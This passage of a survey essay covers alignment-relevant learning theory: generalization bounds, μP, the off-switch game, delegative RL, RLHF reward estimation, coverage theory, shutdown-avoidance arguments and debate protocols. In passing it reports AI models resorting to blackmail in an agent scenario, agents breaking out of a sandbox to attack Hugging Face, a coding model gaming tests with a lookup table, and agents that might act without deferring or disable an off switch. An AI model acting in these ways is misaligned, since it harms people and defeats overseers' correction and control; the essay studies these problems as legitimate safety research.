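Test error barely changed between the three setups. Switching from SGD to Adam changed the path norm by a factor of about a million, and lowering Adam's learning rate reversed the change. The second row contradicts the idea that more data helps by reducing the path norm, which the first row alone might suggest.

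The path norm also kept changing after the network had learned to classify every training image correctly, even though performance changes little from that point. It declined slowly with SGD and kept rising with Adam. When Zhang and Louis replaced some of the labels with wrong ones, changing Adam's learning rate tenfold reversed the relationship between the path norm and the share of wrong labels.

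Many networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale their input to a standard size. Multiplying the weights before such a layer by ten leaves the network's output the same but can make the path norm ten times larger. Zhang and Louis prove that a suitable schedule of rising learning rates can inflate the weights in this way throughout training without changing any prediction. Any measure that depends on the raw size of the weights will then grow.

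A standard PAC-Bayes measure was steadier, but it gave almost the same values for three image datasets of very different difficulty. The tightest compression bounds for image networks were not much better as explanations. Their complexity term stayed nearly flat as the data increased, and most of the bound came from the compressed network's errors on its training data. A tight bound therefore need not explain why the original network generalises.

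Defenders of these measures can reply that optimisers affect which solution a network finds, so a good measure should respond to them. Zhang and Louis agree when the predictions change, but object to measures that change substantially while the predictions and error stay the same. They prefer to measure the probability that a network with random weights would fit the training data. This measure tracked the difficulty of the datasets well, but its calculation doesn't use the optimiser, so changing the optimiser cannot affect it.

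The experiments used small image datasets, and language models might behave differently. But developers routinely adjust optimisers and learning rates, and a measure that fails after such an adjustment is unlikely to work when training moves from human preferences to automatic checks.

Göring, Zhang, Louis and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Parameter Space*, try to avoid the problem by ignoring the weights. They take the network's last internal representation of each image and classify new images by their nearest neighbours in that representation. Their bound is the sum of this simple classifier's error, how often it disagrees with the network, and how often the network's predictions change when it is trained without part of the data. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the bound was 8 points above the test error. In another experiment, they disrupted the way the representation groups images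 of the same class. The network still memorised its training data but no longer generalised, which is better evidence of causation than any correlation with the path norm.

### What a tight bound would miss

A tight bound on pretraining loss would not rule out most alignment failures, because they tend to appear when the data or the objective changes. Suppose a bound guarantees an error of at most 0.1 on the training distribution, and a share $s$ of deployment situations are of a kind that training never included. The error in those situations could be as high as 1, so the bound for deployment as a whole is $0.1(1-s) + s$. If $s$ is 2%, this is 0.118, which is still useful as an average. But if shutdown requests make up that 2%, the model could fail on all of them without exceeding the bound.

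For the CoinRun agent, a bound could have correctly guaranteed good performance on new levels of the same kind as those in training, but it would not have covered levels where the coin had moved. Similarly, a bound computed on the chat data used to align Anthropic's Claude 4 models would not have covered the agent scenario in which they resorted to blackmail.

A change of objective causes a separate problem. A language model with no generalization gap predicts new web text as well as the web text it was trained on, including text in which people lie and make threats. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that comparing the quality of a model's writing with that of natural text may be more relevant than bounding its prediction loss.

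Averages also hide rare events. If an agent does something disastrous once in a million tasks, this adds at most 0.000001 to an average loss between 0 and 1. The bounds for language models are thousands of times too loose to rule out a difference this small. Held-out testing is not an easy solution either, because a developer would need about three million independent tests without a failure to establish, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below one in a million.

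Lamb and colleagues' certificate for a judge holds only if the model the judge monitors keeps the same weights, system prompt, sampling method and mix of prompts. When a judge supplies rewards during reinforcement learning, the policy changes with every update, so the certificate stops applying almost immediately. Zhu and colleagues' bound can cover a new source of tasks, but only if the developer has labelled examples from it, and the bound then no longer depends on description length and is just an ordinary test result. Bounds for preference learning instead make assumptions about coverage, which address part of the problem, but none of these methods helps with situations that nobody thought to sample.

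### Learning rates that transfer

Generalization bounds seem to have had little or no effect on deep learning practice, since testing on held-out data is an easier way to estimate how well a model generalizes. But there is at least one good counterexample to the broader claim, sometimes made by critics, that deep learning theory has never affected practice.

A learning rate that is too low wastes computation, and one that is too high makes training unstable. Trying many values on the largest models takes too much computation, so developers would like to find the best value on a small model and reuse it. But under the standard setup, the best learning rate falls as the model gets wider.

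In a layer with $n$ inputs, each output is a sum of $n$ terms. At each step, Adam, a standard optimiser for language models, changes each weight by about the learning rate $\eta$. These changes tend to push the output in the same direction, so one step changes it by an amount proportional to $\eta n$. At the same learning rate, the output of a layer 32 times as wide therefore changes 32 times as much. Dividing the learning rate by 32 corrects for this, so a rate of 0.004 at width 256 becomes 0.000125 at width 8,192.

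*Tensor Programs V* (2022) turned this kind of reasoning into a method for tuning large models. It uses the maximal update parametrization, or μP, a set of rules for scaling each layer's learning rate and initial weights with width. The rules come from an analysis of infinitely wide networks. In that limit, every workable way of scaling either leaves the network's internal features at their random starting values or lets them change during training, as μP does. With μP, developers can tune a small model and apply the same settings to a large one. *Tensor Programs V* tested this on machine translation and language-model pretraining, and released software for it.

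Theory led to a training method in this case, but the explanation of why the method works is less certain. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) point out in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that the theory describes a limit and does not fully explain why transfer works so well at the widths developers use.

*Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) tested language models with up to a billion parameters and found that learning rates transferred well only when weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, did not depend on the learning rate. In the usual version of Adam with weight decay, the shrinkage is proportional to the learning rate, so when μP divides the learning rate by 32, it also makes the decay 32 times weaker. The paper concludes that independent decay is a central reason for successful transfer. If so, the method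 developers have been using works partly for a reason outside its theory.

### The 2026 dispute over deep learning theory

Simon and colleagues present hyperparameter transfer as an early success of a new science they call "learning mechanics", by analogy with physics. Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose before training, such as the learning rate. Simon and colleagues want learning mechanics to predict the average behaviour of training instead of proving worst-case limits. They respect classical learning theory, but argue that neural networks generalise better than it can guarantee or explain.

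Theorists have made some accurate predictions about training. One concerns sharpness, a measure of how steeply the loss curves around the current weights. When a network trains on all its data at once with learning rate $\eta$, the sharpness typically rises to about $2/\eta$ and stays there. Theorists have since worked out why it stabilises, and their equations closely match the weights' path. Nobody can yet predict from theory how fast a model's loss will fall with size and data, although the empirical laws that describe this already guide how developers allocate computation.

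The paper acknowledges that, at present, "theory plays little role in the day-to-day practice of deep learning". Its critics think this admission weakens the confident title. They argue that most of the field's results explain things practitioners already knew, and that hyperparameter transfer, the main exception, hardly needed the theory. In their view, developers could have found the scaling rule by experiment or from a toy model, and the single-layer calculation above supports this. But the rule is useful even if someone could have found it more simply, and *Tensor Programs V* worked out the details for every layer of a real model. Laboratories disclose too little about how they tune their models to show how widely they use the rule.

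Theorists also disagree about what current theory is missing. Some take the difficulty of connecting it to frontier models as a sign that it needs a theory of data. The random-label experiment supports this view, since the same network generalises or fails to generalise depending on its labels. Simon and colleagues reply that a theory of data is necessary but not sufficient, because an explanation also has to cover how a network finds the structure in its data.

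Newer theory still produces methods. Litman and Guo derive a small change to Adam that updates a weight only when the training examples agree strongly enough about its direction. In their tests, the change improved DPO on noisy preferences while keeping the policy three times closer to its reference. This result would matter for alignment if it held at scale, because the change reduces the influence of mistaken labels and drift from the starting policy.

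But learning mechanics has a narrower aim than its title suggests. Simon and colleagues hope it will provide foundations for AI safety, but they leave the meaning of what a network has learned to interpretability research, which studies the network's internal mechanisms. A complete theory of learning rates and loss curves could predict how quickly the CoinRun agent would master its training levels without showing whether it was running to the coin or to the end of the level.

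## Guarantees for learning what people want

The CoinRun agent ran to the end of the level because its training never separated that goal from reaching the coin. One response is to build an agent that treats its goal as unknown, which would give it a reason to watch people, ask them questions and accept correction. Theorists study such agents using *assistance games*, in which a human and a robot share a payoff but only the human knows what it is.

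### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies shutdown using a very simple game of this kind. The robot can act without asking, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it continue or switches it off. The action is worth $U$ to both of them, and switching off is worth 0. The human knows $U$, while the robot has only a probability distribution over the possible values of $U$.

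Suppose a coding agent is considering whether to delete some old files. There is a 0.6 chance that the user wants them gone, which makes the deletion worth +1. Otherwise the user still needs them, and the deletion is worth −2. The agent's options have these expected values:

- Deleting at once is worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Waiting for a human who always decides correctly is worth 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

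Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that with a perfect human, who blocks only harmful actions, waiting for the human's decision is never worse than the alternatives. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad, because the human's decision shows the robot whether $U$ is positive.

If the human instead decides wrongly 45% of the time, a good deletion goes ahead with probability 0.55 and a bad one with probability 0.45, so waiting is worth 0.33 − 0.36 = −0.03. The agent then does better to switch itself off, as it does whenever the human's error rate is above about 43%.

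A more confident agent fails in a more dangerous way. If the agent is 90% sure that the user wants the files gone, deleting at once is worth 0.7 and waiting for the same human is worth about 0.41, so the agent deletes without asking. It would do the same with any human who errs more than 18% of the time. An agent that is certain the deletion is good has no reason to wait for anyone who ever makes mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't treat this as always bad. They point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

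They also derived a formula for robots whose belief about $U$ is normal, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The advantage of waiting over the next best option is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, \mathbb{E}[\pi_H'(U)] - |\mu| \Pr(C)$$

$\pi_H(U)$ is the chance that the human permits an action worth $U$, and $\pi_H'$ is how fast that chance rises with $U$. $C$ is the event that the human overrides the robot's best guess. The first term is the benefit of consulting someone whose decisions track $U$, and it grows with the robot's uncertainty. The second term is the loss the overrides would cause if they were random.

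A designer can't simply make the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that is less certain than its evidence warrants is less useful. The loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from.

*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) criticises the normally distributed belief and the original model of human error as typically unrealistic, and works out the robot's choice for arbitrary beliefs and errors. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) extends the game to players who don't see everything, where even a perfectly rational human can block a good action because they lack some of the robot's information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that in their game the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about $U$, and that a robot with another source might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for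 itself.

### What RLHF left out

The game requires an agent with an explicit probability distribution over what people value. No published training recipe since InstructGPT's has supplied one. InstructGPT's reward model gives each response a single score, and nothing in training requires the policy to represent how likely that score is to be wrong.

Training several reward models would produce a rough distribution over rewards, but averaging their scores discards that distribution. In an ordinary Markov decision process, an agent that is uncertain about the reward behaves exactly like one that knows the average reward, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that this holds only when the agent can't learn more about the reward as it acts. InstructGPT couldn't learn more as it acted because each training episode ended with its first response. Longer agent tasks leave time to ask the user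 a question, but in recent training recipes the reward still comes mostly from a test suite or a rubric, so the agent can often score well without finding out what a particular user wants.

Language models ask clarifying questions and usually stop when told to. They could have learned both habits from human text and preference training, without calculating what a person's decision reveals. The game predicts more specifically that an agent will defer more when it is more uncertain about the task, and less when the human is less reliable. Experiments on shutdown have varied the wording of requests and whether the agent can verify them. Varying how competent the requester appears would be a better test of this theory.

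### Learning with an adviser

A different kind of guarantee limits *regret*, which is the difference between the expected reward of the best policy for an environment and that of the agent. Some regret is unavoidable because the agent must learn about its environment as it acts. A useful regret bound shows that the average regret per step shrinks towards zero as the agent plans further ahead.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) begins with a case where no such bound is possible. One action earns a reward of 1 on every step. The other leads to a trap, a state where the agent earns 0 forever. If the agent doesn't know which action is which, whichever it tries first leads to the trap in one of the two possible environments. Most earlier theory avoided this problem by assuming that there are no traps or that the environment resets after each episode.

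Kosoy instead gives the agent an adviser. On each step the agent can act or delegate, in which case the adviser acts and the agent watches. The adviser has to meet two conditions in every state:

- It never takes an action that destroys long-term value.
- It takes an optimal long-term action with probability greater than some fixed $\epsilon$.

The agent starts with a list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the adviser's behaviour. It repeatedly picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current beliefs, and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether the adviser might take that action under every hypothesis it hasn't ruled out. If so, the action is safe, because the adviser never enters traps. Otherwise, the agent delegates to the adviser.

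In the example with two actions, the adviser avoids a different action under each hypothesis, so the agent can't be sure that either is safe. It delegates once, and the adviser's choice rules out one hypothesis. The agent can then act safely on its own.

For $N$ hypotheses and $A$ actions, Kosoy proved that an agent of this kind can achieve

$$\text{regret} < C\left(N^6 \ln N \left(\tfrac{1}{\epsilon} + A\right)(\bar t + 1)\right)^{1/4} (1-\gamma)^{1/4}$$

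when the discount rate $\gamma$ is close enough to 1. Regret here lies between 0 and 1, $C$ is a constant, and $\bar t$ measures the cost of mistakes the agent can recover from. The agent plans roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead. Planning 10,000 times further ahead divides the bound by ten and multiplies the number of delegations by about ten.

The bound depends much more heavily on the number of hypotheses. If that number doubles, the agent has to plan more than 64 times as far ahead to keep the same guarantee. With 1,000 hypotheses and $C = 1$, the bound is vacuous unless the agent plans more than $10^{18}$ steps ahead.

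No laboratory system meets the theorem's conditions. The agent's finite list of hypotheses must include the true environment and a correct account of the adviser. The adviser must never make an irreversible mistake, which no human can promise, especially in unfamiliar states. The agent must also know the reward function in advance, and that function must be the same under every hypothesis, so the agent learns how the world works and when to ask for help, but not what people want.

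Laboratories also train agents in the way Kosoy wanted to avoid. An agent in a sandbox can make a fatal mistake thousands of times because the sandbox resets. This is sensible as long as the sandbox contains the agent, but the OpenAI agents working on ExploitGym broke out of theirs and attacked Hugging Face, which resetting the sandbox could not undo.

Kosoy had in mind tasks such as surgery, rescue and controlling a spaceship, where a fatal mistake is unacceptable and no simulation is realistic enough for training. The wider research programme, the learning-theoretic agenda, is more ambitious. *The Learning Theoretic Agenda Status 2023* describes a hypothetical alignment protocol, Physicalist Superimitation, which is meant to learn a user's values reliably and act on them. According to the introduction to *Interview with Vanessa Kosoy*, the agenda's supporters want formal theory because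 everyday-language arguments about whether wanting things leads to power-seeking become "a clash of intuitions".

On this view, the theorem is a step towards working out what a trustworthy agent would need, and it is no objection that current models don't meet its conditions. That is a reasonable defence of the research, but it means we can't learn much from experience with current models about whether the programme is succeeding. Kosoy and a collaborator known as Diffractor have since extended the programme by deriving regret bounds for models that give a set of possible probability distributions instead of a single one, so a hypothesis can leave some details open.

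### When a plain estimate of the reward fails

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, studied a method much closer to what laboratories use. They assume that the reward is linear:

$$r(x, y) = \theta \cdot \phi(x, y)$$

Here $\phi$ is a fixed list of $d$ numbers describing the prompt and response, such as the output of a pretrained model's last internal layer, and $\theta$ is an unknown list of weights. People's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, with these rewards as the hidden scores.

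The simplest way to estimate $\theta$ is *maximum likelihood*, which picks the weights that make the observed choices most probable. InstructGPT's reward model is estimated this way. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao proved that the error shrinks in proportion to $\sqrt{d/n}$ with $n$ comparisons, but only when measured along the differences that the comparisons tested. A policy trained to maximize the estimated reward may therefore favor outputs that the comparisons barely covered, where the bound does not ensure a small error.

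Suppose people have compared explanations A and B 1,000 times, and A usually wins. Explanation C is much worse, with a true reward 2 points below A's, but it has been compared only once, with A. It had a 12% chance of winning, and it won. Because C has no recorded losses, maximum likelihood gives it the highest score allowed, and a policy trained on that estimate always writes C. Another million comparisons of A and B wouldn't help. With 20 bad explanations like C, each compared with A once, the chance that at least one wins is 92%.

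A pessimistic method keeps every set of weights reasonably consistent with the data, scores each policy under the weights that are worst for it, and picks the policy with the highest score. One comparison gives so little information about C that its worst plausible score is very low, so the method chooses A.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao constructed a problem with four possible responses where the plain estimate leads to an average loss of at least 0.1 however many comparisons there are. The pessimistic method's loss shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. Their general guarantee for it, slightly simplified, is

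$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \;\leq\; \frac{C}{\kappa}\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}\;\left\|\Sigma^{-1/2}(\phi^* - v)\right\|$$

The left side is the loss compared with the best policy, and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails. The last factor measures coverage. $\Sigma$ records how much the comparisons varied in each direction, $\phi^*$ is the average description of the best responses, and $v$ is a reference point. The factor is large if the best responses differ from the reference in ways the comparisons rarely tested. The data therefore have to cover good responses well but can leave out bad ones.

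The bound is too loose to estimate the loss of a real system. With 4,000 features and 100,000 comparisons, the square root is about 0.2. If scores range from −5 to 5, $1/\kappa$ is about 150, so the product is about 30 even if $C$ is 1. The largest possible loss is 10, so the bound is vacuous unless the coverage factor is small.

The qualitative lesson about pessimism has held up better. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao interpret InstructGPT's KL penalty as a rough form of pessimism, since it keeps the policy near responses that the data cover. This gave a justification for a practice OpenAI had described a year earlier. The interpretation works only if the comparisons involve responses like the starting model's, because KL divergence measures distance from that model and not from the data. Taking the lowest score from an ensemble of reward models is also pessimistic, and it reduced overoptimization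 in experiments.

InstructGPT's developers split each ranking of several responses into pairs. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao showed that fitting the whole ranking at once uses large datasets more efficiently, although both methods converge on the right answer.

The assumptions behind these guarantees are still far from practice. The linear model assumes fixed features, but OpenAI trained the whole reward model, not just its last layer, so the features changed too. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* treats as open whether RLHF would produce a good reward function if it ran forever. Under the linear model it would, for responses that the comparisons cover, but real preferences may not fit that model. Aouad and colleagues avoid choosing an estimator by asking how much any method could gain from the same comparisons. Tasks scored by automatic checks don't use comparisons, so there is nothing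 for the theory to estimate.

### What the starting model can already do

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Coverage Principle*, ask about the coverage of the starting model instead of the data. Let $\pi$ be a source of good responses and $\hat\pi$ the model. Their *coverage profile* is the share of the source's responses that the model makes at least $N$ times rarer:

$$\text{Cov}_N = \Pr_{y \sim \pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\hat\pi(y \mid x)} \geq N\right]$$

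Despite the name, a lower value means better coverage. Suppose 5% of the source's responses are at least 16 times rarer in the model, so $\text{Cov}_{16}$ is 0.05. This theory then guarantees that best-of-n sampling with 96 responses comes within 0.10 of the source's success rate. Chen and colleagues prove that good coverage is necessary and sufficient for best-of-n to succeed, up to factors like these.

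Pretraining loss can be a poor guide to coverage. Suppose one response in 10,000 from the source is of a rare kind, and a training set of 1,000 contains none. A model that copies the frequencies in this set gives the rare kind probability zero. Its KL divergence from the source is infinite, yet it covers 99.99% of the source's responses. Chen and colleagues prove that ordinary next-token training can achieve good coverage even when the loss over whole responses is large. Their guarantee does not depend explicitly on response length, so it is more relevant to later training than generalization bounds on the pretraining loss.

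Coverage should also matter for reinforcement learning with pass-or-fail rewards. DeepSeek-R1-Zero made 16 attempts at each question. With that many attempts, a model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 15% chance of at least one success, while a model that succeeds 0.01% of the time has a 0.16% chance. When every attempt fails, no attempt is better than the group's average, so the model learns nothing from that question. This reasoning isn't a proof, because success on easier questions can help with harder ones. Chen and colleagues say only that some form of coverage is thought to be necessary for this kind of training.

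Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, tested the idea by rewarding models only for producing a particular film quotation:

| Model | Success before RL | Success after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The largest model learned nothing because it never produced the quotation. After fine-tuning raised its starting rate to 42.8%, the same reinforcement learning increased that rate to 100%.

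A more informative reward can overcome poor coverage. Training with a pass-or-fail reward raised a model's success rate on one competition mathematics problem from 3.9% to only 10.2%. When a language-model judge gave partial credit for any of five key steps, the rate reached 92.2%. The model could find the steps separately even though it rarely put them all together. Clay and colleagues built this reward for a single problem whose solution they knew, and accurate partial credit is much harder to provide for thousands of problems.

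### From coverage to a fine-tuning method

Unlike the other guarantees in this area, coverage theory quickly led to a practical method. *TailSFT* (Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues, 2026) changes the fine-tuning that comes before reinforcement learning. Ordinary fine-tuning keeps raising the probability of every example, including those the model already handles well, which can take probability away from other useful responses. TailSFT skips the examples in each batch whose loss has fallen most since training began.

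Malladi and colleagues tested TailSFT on OLMo-3 7B, an open model, with 18 combinations of training data and benchmark. The chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeded rose in 15 of them, by up to 16.8 percentage points. They then ran the same reinforcement learning from ordinary and TailSFT models in five settings, and starting from TailSFT raised final single-attempt accuracy by 1.2 to 3.9 points in all five. In one coding test, the TailSFT model scored lower than the ordinary one before reinforcement learning (51.4% against 53.0%) but higher afterwards (73.5% against 69.6%), so a developer choosing between them by their earlier scores would have picked the one that ended up worse.

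*Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) found a similar benefit in robotics. An earlier pretraining checkpoint of a robot policy, chosen for its coverage, performed better than the final checkpoint after the same amount of reinforcement learning. But coverage didn't rank all the checkpoints correctly. For much earlier ones, the result could depend on the task and on how long reinforcement learning lasted.

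This is real use, but so far on a modest scale. TailSFT and *The Coverage Principle* share four authors, and a 7-billion-parameter model is far from the frontier. None of the published frontier recipes discussed earlier credits the theory.

Coverage theory probably stayed relevant partly because it assumes little about the learner. The off-switch game requires an agent with beliefs about human values, and Kosoy's theorem requires one that can reason over a complete list of possible environments. Coverage requires only a model that assigns probabilities to responses, which every language model does, and developers can estimate coverage by drawing samples and counting successes. It also helped that Chen and colleagues wrote about the pipeline laboratories already had, so their theory has had little time to become outdated. However, its proofs do make strong assumptions, including that some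 model in the class being trained matches the data distribution exactly.

The theory's guarantee is also weaker, since it concerns only whether training can find responses that earn the reward, whatever the reward measures. On tasks that the coding model games more often than it solves honestly, the model covers the lookup table better than an honest solution, so reinforcement learning will probably find the lookup table first.

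Developers might be able to use the same fact for safety by making a known shortcut so rare before reinforcement learning that the model never gets rewarded for it. Clay and colleagues did something similar when they trained four models not to produce the film quotation. After reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward, all four still produced it 0% of the time. When they trained a model not to produce the answer to the mathematics problem and then gave partial credit, it still never reached the answer, but it relearned many of the steps towards it.

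## Which kinds of assumption last

Each of these theories makes several assumptions, and changes in training affected some far more than others. The table gives one assumption of each kind.

| Kind of assumption | Case | What changes in training did to it |
|---|---|---|
| Relation between proxy and true reward | Skalse and colleagues: the two rewards rank some policies differently | Left it true, because reward models, unit tests and model judges are all imperfect |
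| Available options | Turner and colleagues: a choice now affects what the agent can do much later | Made it false when episodes shrank to one response, then true again for long agent tasks |
| Amount of selection | Kwa and colleagues: a KL penalty holds the policy near its reference | Made it false in some reasoning recipes and weaker in others |
| The learner | Off-switch game: the agent has explicit beliefs about what people want | Never made it true, because no published recipe supplies such beliefs |
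| The data | Chen and colleagues: the starting model gives good responses enough probability | Made it true for many tasks, because training now starts from a pretrained model |
| Architecture or a mathematical limit | μP: the network is infinitely wide | Left it false, though its learning-rate rule still helps at real widths |

You can't predict whether an assumption will last from its kind alone. Skalse and colleagues assume that the proxy is imperfect, which has held throughout the changes in training. Most theorems about proxies also assume that the proxy is fixed, which fails for DeepSeek-V4.

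A better predictor is whether anyone had a reason and a way to break the assumption. GLM-5's developers, for example, dropped the KL penalty to speed up learning. Proxies remain imperfect because nobody knows how to build a perfect one, though developers would gain from it. Developers have no reason to give up coverage, because it helps reinforcement learning. Giving a model explicit beliefs about human values would have taken extra work, and models became useful without them.

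Training can also break an assumption without anyone intending it. If a scorer makes an error that the policy can exploit, reinforcement learning makes the exploit more common. The assumption that the scorer is accurate may therefore be nearly true at the start of training and false by the end.

Assumptions that take a mathematical limit are an exception, because they were never true. Simon and colleagues compare them to the thermodynamic limit, in which physicists treat a gas as having infinitely many particles. A large quantity of gas behaves almost exactly like an infinite one, so the assumption causes little error. The usefulness of a limit depends on how quickly real systems approach it, which only experiments on real networks can show.

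### When false models agree

Biologists faced a similar problem long before alignment researchers did. A model of predators and prey has to leave out nearly everything about the animals, which makes its conclusions hard to trust. In 1966 the population biologist Richard Levins suggested studying the same question with several models that make different simplifications. If they all give the same answer, it probably doesn't depend on any one of the simplifications.

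The philosopher Michael Weisberg later set out this method, called *robustness analysis*, in more detail. Researchers find a result that many models share, then look for the structure in those models that produces it. They conclude that if a real system has that structure, it will show the result, other things being equal. In Weisberg's example, many different models predict that a pesticide that kills both predators and prey will make the prey more common relative to the predators. Researchers still have to observe a particular field to learn whether it has the structure that produces this result.

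Critics of Levins, including Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober, pointed out that models can also give the same result because they share a mistake, so it is important to check what the models have in common.

The claim that agents tend to avoid shutdown is a good test case because researchers have derived it for several kinds of learner. Turner and colleagues assumed an optimal agent. Turner and Tadepalli replaced optimality with retargetability. Krakovna and Kramar assumed a trained agent whose goal fits its training data, and Tarsney assumed an agent that maximises expected utility over lotteries. Thornley didn't draw goals at random. Some of these models don't assume optimality, so the conclusion can't depend on it.

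In Turner and Tadepalli's video game example, a player who picks the best final outcome usually survives, but a player who picks the highest immediate reward usually dies. The survival result therefore seems to need an agent that chooses actions by where they eventually lead, in a situation where surviving leaves more outcomes open. All the models that predict survival share this structure. Most also assume that goals vary widely, which Thorstad attacks, so their agreement is no defence against his criticism.

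Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, argue that a model trained by pretraining and RLHF could acquire this structure. They say a policy plans towards an internal goal if it meets three conditions:

- It represents outcomes that its behaviour could influence.
- It represents predictions about which plans lead to which outcomes.
- It consistently uses both to pick actions that it predicts will lead to some favoured set of outcomes.

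A network could meet all three conditions without containing a reward function. Ngo and colleagues expect training to favour such planning because it uses limited data efficiently, especially on long tasks. They cite a network that had learned to play capture the flag and had neurons that became active when an opponent took its flag. This is evidence for only the first condition. They say it is an open question how much existing policies plan in this way.

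The argument is informal, and it too makes assumptions about training. It assumes that people give flawed feedback and that developers don't update the model after release. Automatic checks have since replaced human feedback for many tasks, although a model that knows where a test suite is weak could exploit those weaknesses much as it could exploit flawed human feedback.

Robustness analysis therefore supports the conditional claim about shutdown quite well. It doesn't show that language models meet the condition, and the ShutdownMod results suggest that these models don't choose based only on how their task turns out.

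### How a weak judge could settle a hard question

Theorems about AI debate are a useful check on the pattern about reasons and ways to break an assumption, because the pattern was not based on them. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a way to supervise AI systems on questions too hard for a person to judge directly. Two agents are trained to argue about the answer in front of a human judge, and each is rewarded for winning. The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

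Suppose Alice says there are 78,500 primes below a million. The true number is 78,498, but the judge can't count that many. Alice must also say how many of them are below 500,000. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. They split that half the same way, and after about 20 splits the judge only has to check whether the single number they still disagree about is prime.

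Irving and colleagues proved that this works for every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the question, however long it takes. The judge needs only polynomial time. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) shows that the judge also needs very few looks at the debate. The number of looks grows only with the logarithm of the question's size, so it doubles when the size is squared.

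The 2018 theorem assumes a judge who applies a fixed procedure without error and debaters who have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. Irving and colleagues only hoped that training would find something close to perfect play. They warned that agents might learn to be honest, forget how to answer a liar, and then lose to one.

Their experiment did not test that hope, because the players found their moves by search and the researchers assigned the honest and dishonest roles. A judge that saw six random pixels of a handwritten digit named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest player and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to commit to one false digit in advance, the judge sided with the honest player 88.9% of the time.

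### The arguments nobody can refute

The assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power turned out to be crucial. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the *obfuscated arguments problem*, in which a dishonest debater breaks an easy question into claims so hard to check that neither debater can find the false one.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate an obfuscated argument with a number that is the product of two huge primes. Alice says the number is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ranges, and claims that no range contains a factor. Both debaters can tell from a quick test that the number isn't prime, so at least one of her claims about the ranges must be false. To show which one, Bob would have to find a factor, and nobody knows an efficient way to do that. If he guesses, he will probably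 challenge a true claim and lose.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) avoids the problem by having Alice write out her whole argument in steps that a person could check. Bob points to one step, and the judge checks only that one. An honest debater can then win with a realistic amount of computation, even against a liar with unlimited computing power.

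The theorem requires that a complete argument exists which people could check, and that both debaters can predict human judgement very accurately. The second assumption would have been wholly unrealistic for an agent trained from scratch, and the paper relies on pretraining to make it plausible. The judge may give different answers on different occasions, but the theorem treats the judge's typical answer as correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens when judges are wrong about some questions.

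When the judge's answers vary, the theorem also requires that small changes in individual judgements have a limited effect on the conclusion. If changing every judgement's probability by at most one percentage point can change the probability of the final answer by at most $K$ points, the number of judgements needed grows with $K^2$ but needn't grow with the length of the argument. That number can still be too large to be practical. With $K = 1$ and the constants in the published protocol, settling one disputed step takes about 20 million judgements.

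Prover-estimator debate drops the requirement to write everything out. Alice breaks her claim into smaller claims, and Bob estimates how likely each is to be true. Alice then picks one and says whether Bob's estimate is too high or too low, and she gains in proportion to his error. If she has hidden one false claim among 1,000 and can't find it herself, Bob gives each claim a 0.1% chance of being false. Alice can't point to any estimate that is far off, so she gains almost nothing by hiding the false claim.

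Honest arguments now have to be *stable*, which means that small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole. Suppose a program works only if all ten of its functions do, and each has a 4% chance of being wrong. If the faults never coincide, the program fails 40% of the time, ten times the doubt about each function. Now suppose the claim is that most studies of a drug say it works, and two thirds of them do. The claim fails only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong. If each has a 4% chance of error, the chance of that is at most 16%, four times the doubt about each study, however many studies there are.

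This multiplier, $\rho$, also affects training, because a developer needs on the order of $\rho^d$ debates of $d$ rounds to get a useful training signal. With five rounds, that is about 1,000 debates for $\rho = 4$ and 100,000 for $\rho = 10$. If Alice can find only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects them even when they are correct.

The guarantee applies at a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, where Alice commits to a strategy and Bob then gives his best response. If nearly every question has a stable argument whose parts Alice can answer, she answers nearly all questions correctly at any such equilibrium. The paper does not prove that training will reach one. It again takes human judgement as the truth in the last round, and leaves systematic human error to future work.

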